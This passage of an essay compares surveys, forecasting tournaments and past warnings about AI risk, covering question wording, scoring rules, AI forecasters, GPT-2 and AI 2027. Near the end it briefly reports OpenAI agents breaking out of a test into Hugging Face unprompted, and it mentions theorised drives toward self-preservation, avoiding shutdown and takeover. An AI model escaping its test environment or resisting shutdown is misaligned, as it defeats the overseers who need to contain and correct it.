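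The panels also differ. Nearly all the Delphi participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Someone who studies AI-designed weapons knows more about them than most people do, but may have chosen the subject because it seemed alarming. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that experts who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than those who don't.

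They add that their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, because 20% and 2% would count as agreeing.

It isn't possible to say how much each of these differences contributes. LEAP's figure is easier to use because its question has numerical thresholds and concerns something people could later agree had happened. The Delphi figures are better for comparing risks.

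### How wording changes the answer

Combining LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one overall risk requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The panel's first report seemed to provide these probabilities. It gave a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be rapid and a 28% chance that it would be slow, with a moderate scenario in between.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The answer is a predicted share of votes, which can be very different from the probability of that scenario.

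A panellist might think rapid progress has only a 10% chance. She might also expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, because people disagree about how impressive AI is. Her best prediction of the vote share would then be 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15%, or 22.5%. Another panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of his colleagues to choose "rapid" anyway. Both answers would help to produce the published figure, though neither panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance.

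After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute asked about the panel's votes because it can count them and grade the predictions, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Some panellists probably answered the simpler question they expected to see, and at least one has admitted doing so. The correction could not establish which question each person had answered.

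Respondents to the 2023 survey were just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts, the research group Grace leads, ran the survey and asked random groups of respondents different versions of the same question. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

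The effects on timing were even larger. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap, but it would still be hard to base a policy on either date.

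The most extreme case comes from a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. In another version, they saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

Someone who had never thought in terms of small probabilities might write 5% to mean "very unlikely". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace doubts that this explains her own results. She argues that a respondent who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and notes that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. These are good reasons not to interpret every 5% as a tiny number. But the experiment suggests that many people have no settled probability of extinction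 and construct one from whatever the survey shows them.

Careful definitions can also cause problems by excluding closely related events. In its ninth wave, LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who had expected governments to intervene very soon therefore got no credit, despite being broadly right.

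### Who is invited and who replies

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,778 responses, or about 15%. Roughly 1,000 of the respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The share of all invitees who held that view could be anywhere from about 5%, if no nonrespondents shared it, to about 91%, if all of them did. The response rate alone can't narrow that range.

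Grace gives several reasons to think that the majority who did not reply are not very different from those who did. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply, but those who had studied in Asia were more worried than average, so having fewer of them would have lowered the estimate.

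Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, yet their median was also 5%. This makes it hard to attribute the result to a small group of worried activists. It also weakens the case for treating 5% as expert knowledge, since these respondents had barely considered the question.

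Some respondents objected to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and distracted people from more urgent problems. The complaint about mechanism is fair, and Grace concedes a related point, that the questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment and some respondents who wrote comments were thinking of outcomes other than extinction. It is therefore an overstatement to say that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction.

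Selection has a much stronger effect when people choose to be in the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports how people who came to hear about the subject answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' 5%. The means were closer, at 50.5% and 16.2%. The wording and answer format also differed, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so self-selection may not account for the whole gap. Still, a headline could attribute the Harvard figure to "people who follow AI" as easily as it could attribute the researchers' figure to "AI researchers".

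Newer surveys have not resolved the question. According to AI Impacts, a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues reached about 50% more researchers than its own 2023 survey, but only 4% of those invited replied. AI Impacts is comparing a rival's work with its own, but the difference in response rates is clear. In October 2025, Grace said the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey were still to come. The most often quoted figures for AI researchers therefore date from October 2023, before the agents that worry Amodei arrived.

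### Disagreement, rankings and frequencies

Surveys are good at showing how much informed people disagree. In 2023, 64% of the AI researchers surveyed gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between LEAP experts accounted for about half the variation in forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's own answers accounted for the other half.

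This evidence shows that many people who understand AI take the possibility of extinction seriously, but that most experts do not expect it. People who consider a particular danger likely can still be optimistic about AI overall. Superforecasters gave the 50-death event a higher probability than experts did, but they were also more hopeful about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

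Rankings are also more trustworthy than the percentages they are based on. If every expert exaggerates every risk by a factor of three, the order stays the same. In the Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks came near the top both when experts rated severity and when they named their three greatest concerns. LEAP's participants put cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a major harm event.

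The Delphi study's rankings are only a rough guide, though. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlap, so which of the two came first means little. The order can also depend on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' greatest concerns but twentieth for severity. Different specialists rated each risk, so an unusually anxious group could push its own subject up the list. Environmental harm is especially vulnerable to this because only 34 specialists rated it.

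In surveys conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5%. Between the last two surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Their median estimate of the danger stayed the same, though one might expect such a large change in timing to affect it. The researchers may have had good reason to think the timing irrelevant, or they may have used 5% as a convenient way of saying that something is unlikely but still worth worrying about. Repeating the question can't show which explanation is correct.

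In LEAP's surveys, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On average, the experts raised their ratings by 0.2 points and the superforecasters by 0.4. Most people stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

AI may be progressing faster than experts expect. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. One forecast on a single benchmark is weak evidence, but if experts do tend to underestimate progress, the rapid-progress row of LEAP's table deserves more attention than the slow-progress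 row.

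## Forecasting tournaments and the limits of measured skill

Experts disagree widely about AI, and a survey can't show which of them to believe. Forecasting tournaments are meant to settle this by scoring participants' probabilities against actual outcomes. The method has worked well for elections and wars. The most ambitious attempt to apply it to human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

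### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers, with prizes for explanations that helped others to forecast better. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

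| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Different expectations about technology caused some of the gap, but not most of it. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who replied went from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts went from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

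The institute could not score forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict one another's forecasts and earn more for predicting them well. The participants who were best at this were less worried. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people.

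The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so a high reciprocal score may show only that someone knows the community's opinions, and may not be a reason to trust them more.

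Months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because they would never face an outcome that proved them wrong. In support, the researchers report that those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

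Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting over a week for feedback and said they had forgotten the question by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated subject. Other readers pointed to who took part. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

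### How scoring rules work

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better.

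Under both rules, you get the best expected score by reporting the probability you believe. If you believe that an event has a 70% chance and say so, your expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying 100% would worsen it to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

The scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for overstating a tiny chance, but can penalize them heavily for understating one. Suppose the true chance of an event is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%. The event almost certainly won't happen, and the penalty is then 0.0001 on the Brier score or 0.01 on the logarithmic score. If a forecaster says one in a million and the event does happen, the logarithmic score is −13.8, compared with −4.6 for someone who said 1%. Anyone who said 0% gets a logarithmic score of negative infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

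A forecaster who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should expect the best score from reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the correct overall probability given those beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* when they infer that forecasters with only a rough idea of a risk do best to report the high end of their range. The essay's own footnote on scoring rules implies that the average is best. The better objection is that a scoring rule may fail to catch people who exaggerate rare dangers, but that objection needs a calculation to support it.

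### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
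| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The results are far from independent, since rapid progress in language models produced all four, so the ratios can't simply be multiplied to give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Together they may be little stronger evidence than a single question. That evidence still weakens the case for dismissing the experts' higher estimates of risk on the grounds that superforecasters know better.

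Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did on both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

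Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend-extending one.

The algorithms did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Track records in general can mislead in this way, because a rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" will have an excellent record until the first catastrophe occurs.

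The institute wanted to know whether more accurate forecasters hold different views about the distant future, so it sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, for AI and for every other danger. A larger set of questions might reveal a relationship, because 38 questions can't separate skill from luck very well among people who score so similarly. But for now, the results give no reason to favor either 0.38% or 3%.

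More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of looking for the disagreement

If the tournament's format caused the lack of persuasion, a smaller and more intensive discussion should have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute held one in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

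The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard had not caused the change. Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, so such a finding would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding by then, because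 years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

Yet the institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points. AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

The participants disagreed mainly about events after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They differed over how much longer AI would take to far exceed humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with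 2450 for the sceptics.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The name "sceptic" is therefore slightly misleading, since these participants mostly expect the danger to come later and more slowly.

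These differences came from the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction. One reader of the report suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because past cases can't supply the evidence. Another thought this was probably true, but replied that a long argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good track records.

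The superforecasters were not persuaded, which is some evidence that the concerned group's argument is weak. But they built their records on questions where it is usually right to assume slow change, and their largest known errors in the tournament's AI forecasts came from expecting too little change. Their skepticism is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it would be about, say, a predicted war.

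### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' scores can't reveal whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability of an event, and a cautious one, who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they find that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that the perfect forecaster scores better. They therefore call such exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

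The calculation is worth redoing because its result depends heavily on an easily missed assumption. In the essay, the two forecasters answer different questions.

If both forecasters instead answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability, *p*, is below 1%. If the event happens, the perfect forecaster falls behind by ln(0.01/*p*). If it doesn't, the perfect forecaster pulls ahead by ln((1 − *p*)/0.99), or roughly 0.01 − *p*. Weighting these two results by their probabilities and averaging over every *p* from 0 to 1 gives the perfect forecaster an advantage of about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025 points per question.

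The variance of the difference is also about 0.000025. The standard deviation, which measures luck on a single question, is therefore 0.005, or about 200 times the advantage. Averaging over *N* questions divides the standard deviation by √*N*. If the average difference follows a bell curve, the perfect forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead when the advantage is 1.645 times this smaller standard deviation. So √*N* must be 1.645 × 200, or 329, and *N* is about 108,000.

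If the forecasters answer different questions, luck matters far more, because one may get easier questions. Each forecaster's logarithmic score has a variance of 0.25 per question, so the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.5. The standard deviation of that difference is about 28,000 times the advantage, and *N* is 2.1 billion for each forecaster.

The essay's footnote gives the variance as "about 0.1" and calculates *N* only from how it grows as the floor gets lower, in proportion to 1/0.01⁴, which produces a hundred million. That proportion is right for different questions, but including the omitted constants would make the answer about 20 times larger.

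| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, in the essay | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| Different for each forecaster, recalculated | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| The same for both | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same for both, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

The bell curve makes the two lower figures for the logarithmic score slightly too small. After 108,000 questions, only about five of the events below 1% would have happened. With so few, the perfect forecaster's actual chance of being ahead is closer to 93%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 140,000 questions.

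For an ordinary tournament, then, Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice. Someone who answered ten questions a day would need 30 years to reach 108,000, and the 2022 tournament had 172. But 99% of those 108,000 questions don't help tell the two forecasters apart, because their true probabilities are above 1%, where the forecasters agree. A tournament of only long shots would need about a hundredth as many questions, which is still more than any human tournament described here had, but not an absurd number.

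A large exaggeration is easier to detect, and detecting it doesn't require comparing two forecasters. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the forecaster gave each event 3%, the experts' median for extinction, about 100 unrelated events would be enough to cast doubt on the forecasts if none of them happened.

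So finding suitable questions is a bigger obstacle than finding enough of them. A tournament could include hundreds of unlikely events, such as bank failures, coups or volcanic eruptions, and show which forecasters overestimate such risks, but it couldn't include a hundred separate chances for AI to wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection when they say that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to AI, and it is stronger than their argument from arithmetic.

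### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

People who follow AI closely now forecast some kinds of progress well. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the AI Digest. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than humans would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

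The forecasters' median predictions were very close on two of five benchmarks. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, they predicted 62%, but the result was 82%. Their revenue forecast was much less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

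Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For most of the benchmarks, about 80% or more of these ranges contained the true figure, but for revenue only 58% did.

The question most closely related to catastrophe was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. One outcome can't show that 30% was wrong. The rating also describes what a model could help someone do, so a correct forecast would have shown little skill at predicting whether anyone would do it.

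The survey has the same limitation as the 2022 tournament. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate on the benchmarks, so their accuracy doesn't help us choose between their longer-run views. All the questions resolved within about a year, and none concerned a rare disaster. Good forecasts of benchmark scores can still improve an estimate of risk indirectly, by showing how soon a dangerous ability might arrive.

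### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems caught up with skilled human forecasters on many short-term questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, the first time an AI had won. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies cautions that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

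Stricter comparisons show the same trend. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. By spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, too small to rule out luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the following season.

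The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July from the institute's own test. But the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but its point is easy to check and matters for predictions about 2100.

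It is also unclear how much judgement the test measures. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and for these the test gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying it, and none did significantly better. The superforecasters and the leading AI system came closest to beating it. In half of the market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the answer was nearly settled.

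AI forecasters could nevertheless help with rare events, because they can answer far more questions than people can. Some ForecastBench entries have already answered about 3,000 market questions, so they could easily complete a test with 1,100 long shots. Developers can also restrict a system to information from before a past date and ask it to forecast later events whose outcomes are now known. With enough old questions about epidemics, bank failures and coups, they could find out whether a system exaggerates familiar kinds of rare danger.

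Such a test would be worth running even on a system with a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

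*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an AI's calibration would extend to longer-range and vaguer questions, such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive. One reason to doubt that it would extend to unprecedented events is that Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time. This advice is sensible for questions that resolve within four months, but the sceptics in 2023 started from the same assumption. A bot that follows it and gives a low probability of extinction therefore does not provide independent evidence that they were right.

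## Past warnings checked against what happened

Forecasting tournaments score only the questions their organisers thought to ask. Public warnings about AI go back much further. Doubters cite alarms that came to nothing, and believers cite early predictions that came true. Both are easy to find because thousands of people have made claims about AI over several decades.

In a fair check, the grader chooses the documents, and the date for judging each one, before looking at the outcomes. The grader works from the original wording rather than headlines, counts misses as well as hits, and applies the same rules to people who said there was nothing to worry about. It helps to grade the kind of problem, its timing and its scale separately, because a warning can be right about one and badly wrong about another. Even a careful grader can't get a meaningful success rate from the best-known warnings,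 because people tend to remember the ones that strikingly came true or strikingly failed.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributed the decision to concern about malicious applications, such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI gave no probability, date or estimate of damage. Newspapers turned this into the claim that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", which is how many people remember it.

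The next day, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who study language processing had reacted mostly negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to get media attention.

OpenAI then released the model in steps. According to MIT Technology Review, the version OpenAI published in February 2019 was 8% of the full size, and the next was about a quarter of it. In August, after releasing a half-size version, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months unless its research partners' findings or signs of misuse changed its mind. It did so in November. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

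The warning about GPT-2 itself looks like a false alarm. But OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable and coherent, and that prediction has held up better. In May 2024 the company reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its later models, including ones from Russia, China and Iran, though none had attracted much of an audience. The academics who called GPT-2 nothing special also judged it poorly, since the models behind ChatGPT descend directly from it.

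### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published its annual survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Billions of people were about to vote, and AI had made convincing fakes cheap. Within weeks, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary anyway, and regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million.

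Nobody has shown that an AI fake decided a national election in 2024. In December, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, but the allegations mainly concerned coordinated promotion on TikTok rather than faked recordings. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and the figure excludes any fakes its fact-checkers missed.

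Kapoor and Narayanan, who also doubt extinction forecasts, examined 78 political uses of AI from that year's elections. In half of them, they found no intent to deceive. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. This helps explain why the warning overstated the harm. AI made fakes cheaper, but cost had not been the main limit on their influence. The dispute over whether biological attacks are rare because people lack the skill or because they lack the motive is also about what limits the harm.

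Some people who expect AI to be very dangerous have accepted the result. The blog Second Thoughts quotes one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, as conceding that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

### Mass job loss

Predictions that machines will soon do everyone's work are about as old as AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

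Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower prediction in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but in 2025 American hospitals were short of radiologists. Reading scans is only part of the job, and radiologists who read them faster can handle more patients. Hinton told the New York Times that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

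In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. One year has passed without anything of the kind, but the period runs until 2030, so it's too early to call the prediction wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now.

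### The early theorists

According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. They would not need to be hostile, since even a chess program designed only to win would play better with more computers. Carlsmith's later argument about power-seeking rests on the same reasoning.

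Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made related arguments in an essay drafted in 2006, and Nick Bostrom developed them in *Superintelligence* (2014). For a long time there were no AI systems to test these claims on.

In 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the same institute, asked Anthropic's Claude to assess how well those three works and a 2013 conversation had held up. He did not vet Claude's assessments. By his summary, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were mostly right about the nature of the problem but mostly wrong about the technology. Some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, though in systems unlike the ones he expected. Claude judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient person in the 2013 conversation.

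Muehlhauser asked Claude to identify false predictions as well as accurate ones, and to look for problems in its own findings. But the exercise still falls short of a fair record. Apart from the conversation, where opinions varied, all the works came from people worried about AI, and nobody gave Claude a comparable set of early reassurances. Muehlhauser himself took part in the conversation, as did Amodei, whose company makes Claude.

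Omohundro reasoned about agents that pursue an explicit goal as efficiently as possible. Today's systems instead first learn to predict text and then practise tasks, and they pick up habits that nobody specified. If the theorists were wrong about how such machines would work, their account of how a disaster would unfold may be wrong too.

They nevertheless predicted something specific that many people found absurd. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Eleven years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. This would have surprised Omohundro much less than it would have surprised someone who thought of AI as a tool that only does what it's told. The incident is weaker evidence that such behaviour ends in a permanent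 takeover, since agents could evade restrictions during a task without any lasting ambition to gain power.

### AI 2027

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and several other forecasters published in April 2025, contains more checkable predictions than most warnings. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. In one ending, AI kills all humans by mid-2030, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

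According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo still considered 2027, the year in the scenario's title, the single most likely year for the takeoff. But his median, the date by which he gave it an even chance, had already moved to 2028.

The forecasters graded themselves in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with what happened and concludes that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, something the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take about 32. The takeoff that the scenario spread over 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Some parts ran ahead of the scenario and others behind:

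| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on several choices. It is an average of the results by category, a method chosen partly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was slightly ahead of schedule when compared with a corrected version of the forecast, but at 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the graph the forecasters originally published, which contained an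 error.

AI Futures Project also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that agents would be useful but unreliable and that models would be good at helping people hack. Some predictions were easy to get right, and the forecasters admit that one of them, their account of how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

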